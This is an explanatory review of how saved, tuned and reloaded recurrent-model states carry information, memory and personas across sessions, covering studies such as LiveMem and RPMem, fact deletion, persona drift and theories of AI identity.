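Young measured how long a tuned state affects Qwen3.5-4B, the hybrid model whose programming score rose by about 24 points with S0 tuning. Young ran the model on the same prompt from the tuned state and from a state of all zeros, then compared the next-token probabilities at each position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence fell along the prompt to 0.03 per cent by the last token. Young doesn't say what this is a percentage of, but it is presumably the divergence near the start. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift in probabilities, so the remaining shift would be about 1.7 per cent of the original.

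Young also looked at 27 problems that the model failed without the tuned state and solved with it. In 23 of them, the two answers differed at the first character. In the other four, they first differed at character positions 16, 28, 32 and 36, counting from 0.

The two findings seem to conflict. The model chooses the first token of its answer from the probabilities after the last prompt token, and these had supposedly become almost identical, yet the answers began with different characters. Young attributes this to a remaining bias just large enough to change which token was most likely. The model always picked the most likely token in this test, so a tiny change in the probabilities could change its choice if two tokens were nearly tied.

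By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D can reverse a lead of at most √(2D) between two probabilities. If the divergence was 1 at the start of the prompt, it would be 0.0003 at the end, enough to reverse a lead of at most 2.4 percentage points. The untuned model's two likeliest first tokens would then have to be within 2.4 points of each other in nearly all of the 23 cases. That is possible if every prompt leads to the same close choice, such as whether to open with code or with a sentence of explanation. But rounding alone produced an average divergence of about 0.00016 between repeated runs of the attention model described earlier. If rounding has a similar effect in Qwen, it would often have changed the first token in these cases too, and the untuned model's score would probably have varied by more than the two points that Young observed.

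A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the tuned state only for changing the answer, not predictions inside the prompt. The effect could therefore be small throughout the prompt and much larger at the first token of the answer. This would resolve the conflict if Young's last measurement was of the model's prediction of the last prompt token, one step before it predicts the answer, but the paper's wording is unclear on this point. Measuring the divergence at the first few tokens of the answer would show whether the effect is larger there, and comparing the states themselves would show how much of the tuned state was left.

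The comparison of first characters is more informative, despite its small sample. Both runs process the same text until their answers diverge, so the difference must come from inside the model. Some influence of the tuned state therefore lasted through the whole prompt in all 27 cases, and in four it lasted through a further 16 to 36 characters of identical output.

The proportion, 23 out of 27, is less certain. All 27 cases come from one training run, and if that run taught the model a single habit, such as how to open an answer, they amount to one observation. Even if the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate between about 67 and 94 per cent. Young doesn't report how often the first character changed in answers that stayed right or stayed wrong, so we can't tell whether an early change was linked to success. There is no such count for LoRA either, and any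 method that changes a model's habits might make its answers diverge early.

Another of Young's experiments fits the idea that higher layers pass the effect on. Tuning only the first eight recurrent layers improved the score by 23.8 points, compared with 19.0 for the middle eight and 13.1 for the last eight. A state in an early layer can change the inputs of many layers above it while the model processes the prompt. But Young tested each group in a single run, and early layers might be more useful for other reasons.

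### Influence carried by the text

Once the loaded state has changed the first token, the effect no longer depends on that state, because the model processes its own output and a different opening changes what it writes next. Suppose a tuned state makes a model start its answer with a list of edge cases instead of code. Even if the state then vanished, the list would still be in the text, and the model would write code that takes it into account. Similarly, if a state makes the first reply in a conversation sarcastic, the model may go on imitating that reply long after the gates have erased the loaded state.

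In a hybrid, the key-value cache can also carry the influence. While the loaded state is still strong, it affects the inputs of the attention layers, which store keys and values computed from those inputs, and these entries don't shrink afterwards. Michalak and Abreu point out that any disturbance during the prompt therefore stays in the cache. When they switched off attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B only during generation, retrieval kept working until one head per layer was left. When they also switched heads off during the prompt, accuracy dropped to 20 per cent at the first reduction in the number of heads.

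To separate these effects, an experimenter needs to reset the state but keep the text, which means starting from a state of zeros and replaying the conversation through the model. Setting the state to zero in the middle of the conversation would not work, because it would also erase what the model has stored about the conversation. Four runs are enough for a basic comparison. In each, the software feeds the model the prompt and a fixed first reply, then lets it write the second reply freely.

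| Starting state | First reply in the text | Possible sources of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Written by the untuned model | None |
| Zeros | Written by the tuned model | The text |
| Tuned | Written by the untuned model | The state and the cache |
| Tuned | Written by the tuned model | All of them |

If the tuned model's reply has nearly the full effect when the model starts from a state of zeros, the influence comes through the text. If the tuned state still has a clear effect after the untuned model's reply, some of the influence remains inside the model. For a hybrid model, a fifth run could keep the key-value cache from the tuned run and replace only the recurrent state with the one computed from zeros.

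The experiment also needs a control, because any unusual state might have some effect. *Beyond Episodic AI* (2026) uses one in its tests of a different kind of recurrent network. After the original context is removed, the network processes unrelated inputs and then answers a question with the correct state, a wrong state or no state. The result counts as memory of specific content only if the correct answer is much more likely with the correct state than with a wrong state or none. For a state file, the wrong state could be one tuned on another task and scaled to the same size.

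Repeating the comparison with first replies of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens would show how each kind of influence changes with distance. The influence carried by the recurrent state should fall at roughly the rate expected from the gate values, with some delay from the higher layers, but the influence carried by the text need not fall at all, because each new reply can renew it.

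## What survives when a state is carried from one session to the next?

When a user returns to a conversation the next day, the system can give the model context from earlier sessions in three ways. It can put the whole transcript before the new message. It can search the old text, or notes made from it, and insert only the passages that look relevant. Or it can load the hidden state left by the last session and process only the new message.

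| Method | What stays exact | What gets compressed or lost | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every word, up to the model's context limit | Usually the oldest text, once the limit is reached | Storage and prompt length grow with every session |
| Retrieved notes | The wording of each note | Whatever the notes omit or the search misses | Storage grows; the prompt stays short |
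| Loaded state | No individual sentence | All the text, into the same numbers | Neither storage nor the prompt grows |

*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes such choices as trade-offs between fidelity, efficiency, ease of editing and the ability to recover the source.

In *RPMem*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens, time and storage needed to carry information across 64 short sessions. Resending the transcript added about 28,500 tokens to each question. Mem0, a program that extracts notes from conversations, added about 440 tokens but took 12.6 seconds to process each new session. The researchers' own system, which has a fixed-size memory, added no tokens and took 0.043 seconds per session. However, the transcript took up 0.14 MiB, compared with 20 MiB for Mem0 and 36.6 MiB for the fixed-size memory.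 At that rate, the transcript would reach 36.6 MiB after about 17,000 sessions.

### How much a fixed-size state can hold

Once a state matrix has used up its perpendicular keys, every new entry corrupts at least one old entry, according to a theorem in *CARVE* (2026). Suppose a row of two numbers stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under the key (0, 1), which gives (10, 5). No third key is perpendicular to both. Adding another 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the row to (13, 9), so the first key now returns 13 instead of 10, the second returns 9 instead of 5, and the new key returns 15 instead of 5. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that recall from an overfull state worsens gradually, whereas some other memory systems drop whole entries.

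Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small recurrent models to memorise random pairs of tokens. The number of pairs a model could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair per 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and one per 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. The number of weights mattered much less. From this they predicted that one layer of their language models, whose state has about 130,000 numbers, could recall about 3,600 pairs. After training on the task, a layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 out of 4,096. The earlier RWKV-7 experiment roughly fits the ratio of one pair per 32 numbers, which gives 256 pairs for a state of 8,192 numbers, compared with the roughly 187 that the model recalled.

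Ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models of about 340 million parameters on web text. They found that only 1.7 per cent of tokens completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same text, so exact recall does little to reduce the training loss. When a rare word had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token, the recurrent models typically gave it only 43 to 59 per cent of the probability that an attention model gave it. They then changed the last fifth of training by repeating sentences within texts and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. With this change, the recurrent models matched an attention model with standard training at long-distance recall, but became slightly worse at general prediction. A state saved from an ordinary model therefore probably holds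 fewer exact details than its size would allow.

### Why a long history can break a model trained from zero

A long history can also damage the model's handling of new text. *Stuffed Mamba* tested Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest could reliably return a five-digit number from anywhere in a text of that length, but beyond 16,000 tokens they mostly failed, even when the number was near the end. The cause was old material interfering with the new, not fading, which should have affected the most recent text least. In one layer, three of the eight heads examined still kept more than 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Making the models forget more improved their predictions without further training. A model learns to forget only if its training texts are long enough, and the length needed grows in proportion to the size of its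 state.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer a more general explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis. A model that always starts from a zero state and trains on short texts encounters only the states that occur early in a text, so it is not prepared for the states that longer texts produce. In a Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, for example, the values in the state were spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

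To test the hypothesis, they trained three existing Mamba-2 models from nonzero initial states for another 100 steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training.

| Starting state during the extra training | Effect on texts much longer than the training texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in the two larger ones |
| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model still failed |
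| Final state of an unrelated text ("state passing") | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | All three models worked up to 32,000 tokens |

The training texts did not have to be longer, as long as the starting states resembled those that real text produces. With 500 steps of state passing, models trained on 2,000-token texts continued to predict well up to 128,000 tokens. *LongSSM* (2024) had already reported a weaker effect of this kind. A small model could handle texts of up to 32,768 tokens to some extent when trained from carried-over states, but not when trained from zeros.

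A state carried through many sessions is like one reached late in a very long text, so a model trained only from a zero state can fail even if every save and load is perfect. Starting from a state that no text would produce is also risky. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started a model from noise during testing, its predictions for the first tokens became much worse.

State passing is not ideal preparation for continuing a conversation, because it starts each training text from the state of an unrelated text. This rewards the model for not letting the old state disturb its predictions, and after this training the models' predictions did depend less on distant tokens. Starting from the previous part of the same text is closer to what a returning user needs, because the old state is then relevant. Neither method made the model ignore old text altogether, and both improved a 780-million-parameter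 model's answers to questions about facts scattered through texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

### LiveMem

In *LiveMem*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a state specifically to carry text that attention can no longer access. They started from Qwen3-4B, a transformer with ordinary attention, and added a recurrent branch to each of its 36 layers. The branch uses Gated DeltaNet-2, a version of the gated delta rule with separate controls for erasing and writing. It processes the same input as the attention, and the layer adds the two outputs. The branch's output weights start at zero, so the extended model initially behaves exactly like the original.

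The branch's state has 18.9 million numbers and takes up 75.5 MB, as much as the model's 16-bit key-value cache for 512 tokens. Attention can use the system prompt and a window of recent text, which held 8,000 or 32,000 tokens in the main tests. When the window is full, the software deletes the oldest chunk from the key-value cache. The model has already updated the recurrent state with that chunk, so the software doesn't need a separate save before deleting it.

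In training, too, most of the history leaves the attention window before the model answers questions about it. If the old text stayed in the window, the model could learn to answer by attending to that text instead of using the state. Only the answer counts towards the loss, and the original weights stay fixed. After 600 steps of this training, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight answers to each prompt and training favoured the better ones.

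#### The overall score

On the 15 tests run on all three systems, LiveMem averaged 0.528, compared with 0.492 for the original model with the same window and 0.389 for a system that retrieved passages. Liu and colleagues did not run retrieval on three other tests, which ask several questions at once. Across all 18 tests, LiveMem averaged 0.519 and the original model 0.458.

The retrieval system was also weak. On two tests whose questions need facts from several documents, it supplied only one passage. It scored 0.117 on one of them, while the original model, with recent text in its window, scored 0.817. LiveMem's overall lead is therefore poor evidence that a state works better than well-designed retrieval.

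The tests on long conversations most closely resemble continuing a session. In the table, LoCoMo and LongMemEval have questions about earlier parts of a conversation, and FactConsolidation has questions about facts that later statements revise. All the systems use Qwen3-4B.

| What the model could use | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | FactConsolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.177 |
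| Recent text and LiveMem's state | 0.314 | 0.302 | 0.175 |
| Text notes rewritten after each chunk | 0.175 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.405 | 0.548 | 0.090 |
| Up to 256,000 tokens of transcript | 0.575 | 0.384 | 0.175 |

LiveMem did better than recent text alone on the first two tests but worse than retrieval. On LongMemEval, retrieval even did better than putting the transcript in the prompt, perhaps because a small model is bad at finding the relevant sentences in a very long prompt.

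#### How much came from the state

Most of LiveMem's improvement did not come from old text stored in the state. Liu and colleagues also tested the trained model with the old text removed, so that it started from a state of zeros and processed only the recent window. It scored 0.294 on LongMemEval, compared with 0.302 when it had processed everything, a difference of four answers out of 500. On LoCoMo the scores were 0.299 and 0.314. The largest difference was on a test with several questions about Wikipedia articles, where the old text raised the score from 0.545 to 0.587. The original model had scored 0.336 on that test, so the training must have improved how the model used text still in the window.

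The researchers then selected the LongMemEval questions for which all the evidence had left the window. LiveMem scored more than ten percentage points above the original model, and its accuracy fell only slightly as they moved the evidence further back. This is the paper's best sign that the state carries useful information over long distances. But the original model lacked LiveMem's training, which had already improved LiveMem's answers even without the old text. Some of the ten points could therefore come from better guesses, which would be about equally accurate at every distance. Running the trained LiveMem on the same questions without the old text would be a better control.

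The state did not help the model recall exact strings. On four tests that hide strings in a long text, LiveMem and the original model had identical scores, between 0.18 and 0.23, with a 32,000-token window. With a 256,000-token window, nearly all their scores were between 0.97 and 1. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and recommend combining the state with retrieval when an application needs exact records.

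LiveMem's experiments test one long stream of text, not a series of separate sessions. Its server discards the state when a request ends, and the next request starts with a state of all zeros. To carry the state into another session, a developer would have to save and reload it like any other state.

### RPMem

Zhao and colleagues update their memory once per session instead of once per token. A frozen encoder processes the session, and another network compresses the result into an array of fixed size, q_t. A gate then combines it with the memory from earlier sessions, h_(t-1):

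h_t = z_t h_(t-1) + (1 - z_t) q_t

The system computes the gate z_t from the old memory and the new session, giving a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. A decoder then turns h_t into a LoRA for the model that talks to the user. The next session begins with slightly different weights and no old text in the prompt. None of these steps requires gradient descent while the system is in use.

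A loaded state fades during a session, but the LoRA affects every token, so its memory fades only between sessions. If z_t were always 0.9, less than 0.2 per cent of a session's contribution would remain after 60 more sessions. The trained gate varied with the content. Contributions from sessions that introduced a new area of the user's preferences lasted longer than those from sessions that added detail to a known area, and a new session reduced older contributions on the same subject more than those on other subjects.

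Developers can also keep the memory array, unlike a state file, when they replace the model, but they have to train a new decoder.

RPMem did well on tests of user preferences. On PERMA, where preferences form and change over several sessions, it scored 85.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B, compared with 72.5 per cent for the full transcript and 80.2 per cent for Metis-9B, another model with a recurrent memory. On PersonaMem-v2, which asks about long user histories, it scored 40.2 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same training examples. PrefEval varies the number of turns between a stated preference and the question that depends on it.

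| System | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPMem | 69.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| LightMem (extracted notes) | 81.3% | 79.1% | 73.5% |
| Mem0 (extracted notes) | 73.1% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 59.3% | 54.6% | 50.7% |

Notes worked better at short distances, and RPMem led narrowly at 300 turns. RPMem's score rose as the distance grew, which is odd because the extra turns shouldn't make the preference any clearer. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate gate on each benchmark's training examples, which gave RPMem an advantage over the note-taking systems. A gate trained on PERMA scored 38.1 per cent on PersonaMem-v2, compared with 45.7 per cent for one trained on PersonaMem-v2. A service with different users and questions might therefore have to train its own gate.

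The changed weights also reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks. It fell from 81.7 to 77.9 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 72.0 to 70.1 per cent on MMLU.

RPMem's results can't be compared directly with LiveMem's, because the tests and the underlying models differ. Preferences may also be easier to compress than exact facts, because even a vague trace of a preference can influence an answer. Zhao and colleagues still see value in stored text for questions that need precise evidence and a source.

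### Correcting and deleting one fact

A state has no separate line for each fact, as a list of notes does, so the usual way to correct a fact is to give the model more text, such as "I have moved to Leeds". The delta rule replaces the old value completely only if the new text produces the same key as the old text.

Suppose the row (10, 0) holds the old value, 10, under the key (1, 0). The correction has the value 5, but the user phrases it differently and the layer computes the key (0.6, 0.8). The row currently returns 6 for that key. With full erasure and no decay, the update changes the row to (9.4, -0.8). The new key now returns 5, but the old key still returns 9.4. The value the model uses would then depend on how someone phrases the question.

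In the FactConsolidation results above, LiveMem's state scored 0.175 on revised facts, no better than the 0.177 for recent text alone. The transcript didn't help either, so the failure can't be attributed to the state. Retrieval scored only 0.090, but it searched the old text without editing it. Notes are easier to correct only if the system changes or removes the outdated ones.

Deletion is harder than correction because the old value should have no influence at all. In the scalar example with a gate of 0.9, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 led to the state 5.61. Subtracting the 1.8 contributed by the input 2 leaves 3.81, but a run over 1 and 3 alone would end at 3.9. The results differ because the deleted token's gate had also shrunk the contribution of the input 1. Someone who knows every gate can correct for this too. *Stuffed Mamba* uses similar arithmetic to remove everything before a chosen point,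 subtracting an earlier saved state multiplied by all the gates since then.

Subtraction works well in a simple enough memory. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tested a store that adds facts together under fixed keys computed from their content. After the researchers subtracted one of five facts, recall of that fact fell to chance and recall of the other four did not drop. But in a stack of recurrent layers, subtraction is inexact for the same reason as joining, because it does not undo the fact's effects on the inputs to higher layers.

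*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) therefore tests an edited state against one recomputed without the unwanted record, checking that the recurrent states and convolution windows are exactly equal. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes how to avoid repeating the whole computation. The real history and a history without the fact are identical until the fact appears, so the system can restore a checkpoint from just before that point and replay only what followed. This means replaying five sessions if the fact appeared in session 60 of 64, or 62 sessions if it appeared in session 3.

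The replay must also leave out later repetitions of the fact. If the model's replies in session 61 mention the old address, replaying them word for word puts the address back into the state. The system has to delete every checkpoint saved since the fact first appeared.

Exact deletion therefore requires the old text, or at least a suitable checkpoint and all the text after it, even though the model can continue the conversation from the state alone. RPMem could delete a whole session in less than three seconds if the service had kept the other sessions, because it would need 63 updates at 0.043 seconds each. A service that has kept only the latest state can add a correction, but it cannot compute what the state would have been without the fact.

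## Does a character continue when its state is saved and reloaded?

A user who reloads a saved conversation may want a character back as well as the facts. Suppose the model has spent an hour playing a gruff ship's captain with a name, opinions and a way of talking. Getting the captain back could mean that the model behaves as it did before, that it can use what the captain and the user said to each other, or that the speaker is the same individual rather than a new one just like it.

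Researchers can compare a character's behaviour and memory by asking the same questions before and after the reload. A tuned state can restore the character's manner of speaking without any of its memories, and a different model that reads the transcript may have the memories but speak differently. Whether the reloaded character is the same individual depends on a theory of identity, and philosophers disagree about identity even for people.

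### Restoring, copying and changing a state

In a purely recurrent model, a run from an intact save gives the same predictions as a run that never stopped, so no test of the replies could distinguish them. The model has no information about how much time has passed unless the new text mentions it. Restoring the state also restores any faults, so a gruff captain who had lost most of his gruffness before the save will not regain it on reloading. Replaying the transcript instead of loading the save gives the same result, apart from rounding differences.

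Loading one file into two conversations gives two captains with the same past. In the scalar example, the saved state 5.61 becomes 9.049 if the next input is 4, and 6.049 if it is 1. Both values include 5.049 carried over from the saved state, but after loading, inputs to one conversation don't affect the other.

A user who wants to undo the last hour of a conversation can load an earlier saved state. The user still remembers that hour, but the loaded state contains nothing from it. Running the missing text through the model again in its original form would restore the later state. If the user instead pastes the text in as a quoted document, the model gets the same facts but ends up in a different state, and the character may talk about the hour as something it has read about.

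Averaging the states of two characters is less predictable. Within one layer, the average state gives the average of the two outputs, but the model as a whole isn't linear, so the result may not be a character halfway between them. Pióro and colleagues showed that a blend can sometimes work by mixing counting and French translation, but they didn't try it with characters. For a captain who has had two separate conversations, the joining rule is a better choice because it approximates running the model once over both texts in order.

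A fine-tuned state holds no record of an earlier conversation. It can make the model play a gruff captain from the first token, but if the captain mentions an earlier meeting with the user, the model has invented that meeting.

When a developer replaces the base model, the old state no longer fits, and only text can carry the character over. This text may be a description, a transcript or, for a tuned state, the training examples. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives an example of what text leaves out. A model that had to rhyme with "grab it" chose "rabbit" internally before it wrote the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

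Carrying a character over as text can also make it repetitive if the system keeps feeding the model the character's own history. In *AutoPersonas*, Li (2026) had eight models generate events in a character's life over 40 simulated days. By one measure, between 79 and 88 per cent of the output repeated earlier themes. Li's company has built a remedy whose workings it keeps secret, but the measurements don't depend on that remedy. A character carried over in this way might remain recognisable but stop developing.

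### States tuned for role-play

The description of RWKV's *FAQ about Fine-Tuning* says that fine-tuning can enable a model to play a specific role, but the FAQ itself covers only error messages. RWKV's state-tuning tutorial gives an example in which it attributes the style of the tuned model's replies to the training texts, which were very short and contained many emojis. The tutorial also claims that state tuning can be used for alignment, but it offers no test of this.

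RWKV users can download a state file made for role-play. According to its page, *RWKV 7 G1 RolePlay State* (2025), the file works in Chinese and English with any character the user chooses. The user loads it and writes a system prompt that begins "You are" and gives the character's name and description. The state therefore supplies a general way of playing a part, while the prompt specifies the character.

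The release notes show how the training data affect that general manner. In September 2025 the developers added more varied data because the replies had become formulaic. In November they controlled the length of the training turns to make the replies shorter, which suits speech software. In October they had retrained the state on the same data for a new version of the base model. This is similar to replaying a transcript through a new model, but for a tuned state. The training texts carry over, but gradient descent has to find new values for the state, and the resulting manner may differ.

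In January 2026 the developers released a version made with MiSS, a method that trains weights, and reported better results. They had also changed the data and the base model, so the results don't show that training weights works better.

*Can RWKV state encode abstract behavioral dispositions?*, a post on GitHub, reports that state tuning reliably transferred style and tone but couldn't add specific facts. It asks whether a state could also hold tendencies such as expressing uncertainty instead of guessing. The report is informal, and the difficulty with facts may come from the training method rather than the state's format, since states computed from text can hold specific facts.

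Developers can also store a character as a LoRA. The system in *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026) switches between two manga characters, Goku and Makima, by swapping LoRAs on one copy of the base model. Unlike a tuned state, a LoRA doesn't fade during the conversation. Swapping LoRAs also preserves what the model has read, whereas loading a second tuned state would erase it and the software would have to replay the text.

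### Persona drift and resumed sessions

A persona can gradually depart from the specified character during a conversation, even without a save. Researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found significant drift in Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

The subject of a conversation affects how far a model drifts from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models along a direction in their activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. The models stayed within the assistant's range while coding and writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models and found substantial drift in some of them during long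 coding sessions. The results may differ because *The Assistant Axis* measured activations, while *ContextEcho* looked for changes in the models' answers, which it found mainly in identity and tone. Compacting the earlier context did not reliably reset the drift.

A written description helps keep a character stable. In *ANIMASK* (2026), models acting out story characters with an explicit persona had average fidelity scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the scores typically didn't fall over time. Without a persona, the models inferred the character from earlier scenes and moved away from it as the transcript grew. Fine-tuning can also help. In *Point of Order* (2025), it reduced average drift from 0.128 to 0.080, although only 12 of 18 comparisons improved. The drift measure was based on how well a classifier could tell which speaker a turn belonged to.

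In a purely recurrent model, the written description of the character fades from the hidden state along with other old text, so the character might drift sooner unless the model's own replies keep renewing it.

The closest experiment to reloading a character used text instead of a recurrent state. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated an agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as if Paul were somebody else. The software included Paul's description in the system prompt when it started a session, but on later turns it resent the conversation without the description. Fraile Navarro recreated this fault and varied what came before a test message.

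| Paul's description in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 automated status checks | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 automated status checks | 37 of 40 |
| On the first turn only | A conversation between Paul and a person | 0 of 20 |
| Restored for the test message | Automated status checks | 0 of 10 |

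For the conversation with a person, the count covers only replies that treated Paul as somebody else. The counts in the other rows also include sessions where the agent failed to recognise the channel it was using or repeated a code meant for the status checks. The conversation could therefore sustain the persona for a while without the description, but a single automated check was enough to disrupt it.

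Some agents went back to talking normally after the user objected. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description throughout. Fraile Navarro adopted the scoring behind these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave similar counts of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. Normal conversation is therefore poor evidence that a persona has returned.

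A recurrent save avoids this fault. The state reflects both the description and the conversation, so the software can't load one without the other. But a developer who rewrites the description and then loads an old state also restores whatever that state retains of the old description.

Other experiments suggest that a model's cached state can hold a persona separately from the text. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They then edited the cached keys and values for the model's own past replies, without changing any words. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The result comes from one conversation, and they call it preliminary.

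*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reports that adding a vector to the state of Mamba or RWKV-v5, an older RWKV design, changed the model's behaviour. This shows that a state can influence dispositions, but the experiments involved editing states, not saving and reloading them. No published study appears to have measured a persona before and after reloading a recurrent state.

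### A test for reloaded characters

A purely recurrent model such as RWKV-7 would be the best model to test, because it has no key-value cache to complicate the result. The model could play a described character for 50 turns. Researchers would then save the state and begin the next session in several ways.

| Start of the next session | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The original run, uninterrupted | How much the answers vary anyway |
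| The restored state | Whether saving and loading work correctly |
| The replayed transcript | Whether rounding affects the character |
| A written summary of the conversation | What a summary loses |
| The character's description alone | What the conversation added |
| A state from another character's conversation | Whether any loaded state would have a similar effect |

The model would answer the same questions about its values, its manner and earlier events in every version. Each question could go to a fresh copy of the state, so no answer would affect the next. *SPASM* (2026) provides a suitable measure of drift, which converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine distance from the same persona's answer before the conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers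 three more measures of a character's consistency with its description, from one line to the next and in its answers to questions.

These scores could miss an agent that keeps Paul's tone but calls itself Claude, so the researchers should also ask the agent who it is. They should score memory separately from style and repeat the questions after 500 and 5,000 tokens of unrelated text to see how long each lasts.

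The restored state should do as well as the uninterrupted run, and if it doesn't, the save is probably faulty. Comparing the restored state with the summary is more interesting, because it would show whether the state preserves parts of the character that the summary leaves out. The researchers could test a tuned state by training one on the captain's replies and comparing it with a written description of him.

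### The Narrative Continuity Test

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) proposes five conditions that must all hold at once for an AI system to remain the same interlocutor over time. The system needs memory that prioritizes important facts, goals that withstand pressure, the ability to correct its own errors, a stable voice and set of positions, and a stable role. The test is a conceptual framework and has no scoring procedure or pass mark.

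Natangelo argues that current language models can't meet these conditions because nothing persists between calls, so the software must resend the conversation each time. Natangelo also argues that longer prompts and retrieval don't solve the problem, because they give the model access to its past without making earlier commitments binding.

The claim that nothing persists is literally false when someone saves and reloads a recurrent model's state, or when a server keeps a transformer's cache. But Natangelo's "identity-bearing state" has to do more than persist. While the model is generating text, that state should rank safety-critical facts above trivia, make corrections binding and limit the system to its authorised role.

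A recurrent state persists and influences every token, but it doesn't provide the ranked and binding commitments that Natangelo has in mind. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the right information takes priority. In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, and it should still affect meal plans in the fifth. Training makes the gates keep what helps predict text, so a long chat about football could weaken the trace of the allergy. If the user corrects a fact, the state may still hold the old version under a different phrasing. Natangelo also wants users to be able to see what the system has stored and how it has changed, but they can't read this from a state made of unlabelled numbers. Even in LiveMem, which trained a state to carry old text, most of the improvement came from something other than the state.

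One of the criteria also gives an odd result for replay. It requires earlier commitments to constrain later behaviour "beyond what is reconstructible from the local prompt". Suppose the captain has promised to stop swearing. If the user restores the state and deletes the transcript, any effect of the promise must come from the state, so the system can meet the criterion. If the user replays the transcript instead, the promise is in the prompt and the system fails, although its state and replies are almost the same. The criterion therefore depends on how a system stores its past, so replies alone can't show whether the system meets it.

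### Is it the same individual?

Users may assume that a character continues because of what they see on the screen. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a chat interface presents one name and one dialogue history even when several models and other programs produce the replies. Naming a state file after a character could strengthen the impression that the replies come from a single individual.

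One group of theories denies that there is such an individual. The pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators* (2022), described language models as engines that can generate a vast range of characters, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) treated chatbot behaviour as role play. On this view, the captain continues as Hamlet does from one performance to the next. The new text has to carry on the part convincingly, but it doesn't matter whether it comes from a restored state, a replay or another model.

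A recurrent state hardly changes this conclusion, but it adds another kind of script, because a tuned state can shape a character without any text. A trained prefix in a transformer's cache can do the same.

Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) discusses a conversation in which Claude described itself and an instance in another window as parallel versions of the same patterns. Shanahan finds value in such imagery but doesn't take it as evidence of an inner life. Two captains loaded from one file would fit the description even better, because they share a past as well as weights.

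*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a more realist view. It argues that a chatbot's character emerges from the interaction between model and user, much like a character that two people sustain together in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. On this view, the character could have something like a mind, and might survive a change to a sufficiently similar model. If the user's contribution is essential, however, a state file preserves only part of what sustains the character, and a copy loaded by a stranger might soon become a different character.

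#### Threads and instances

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the four candidates Chalmers considers for what we talk to: the model, the hardware, a virtual instance and a thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison of these virtual entities to an online shopping cart, which is one persistent object even though computers around the world may run it.

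A state file is a natural way to connect one stage of a thread to the next. Restoring it continues the thread, and loading it twice splits the thread in two. Rolling back to an earlier state starts a new branch from that point, and averaging two states could merge their threads. A tuned state has no earlier conversation, so its thread begins when someone first uses it. A transformer's transcript or saved cache can continue a thread in the same way, so these conclusions don't depend on recurrence.

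Chalmers thinks the thread continues when the model changes during a conversation, because the new model receives the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think the conversation then has a succession of minds, because the new model can't use the old one's internal representations and has to build its own. On their view, a restored state is the easiest case, since nothing needs rebuilding. Replay is less clear, because it may start a new instance each time or reconstruct the internal states of a single continuing instance.

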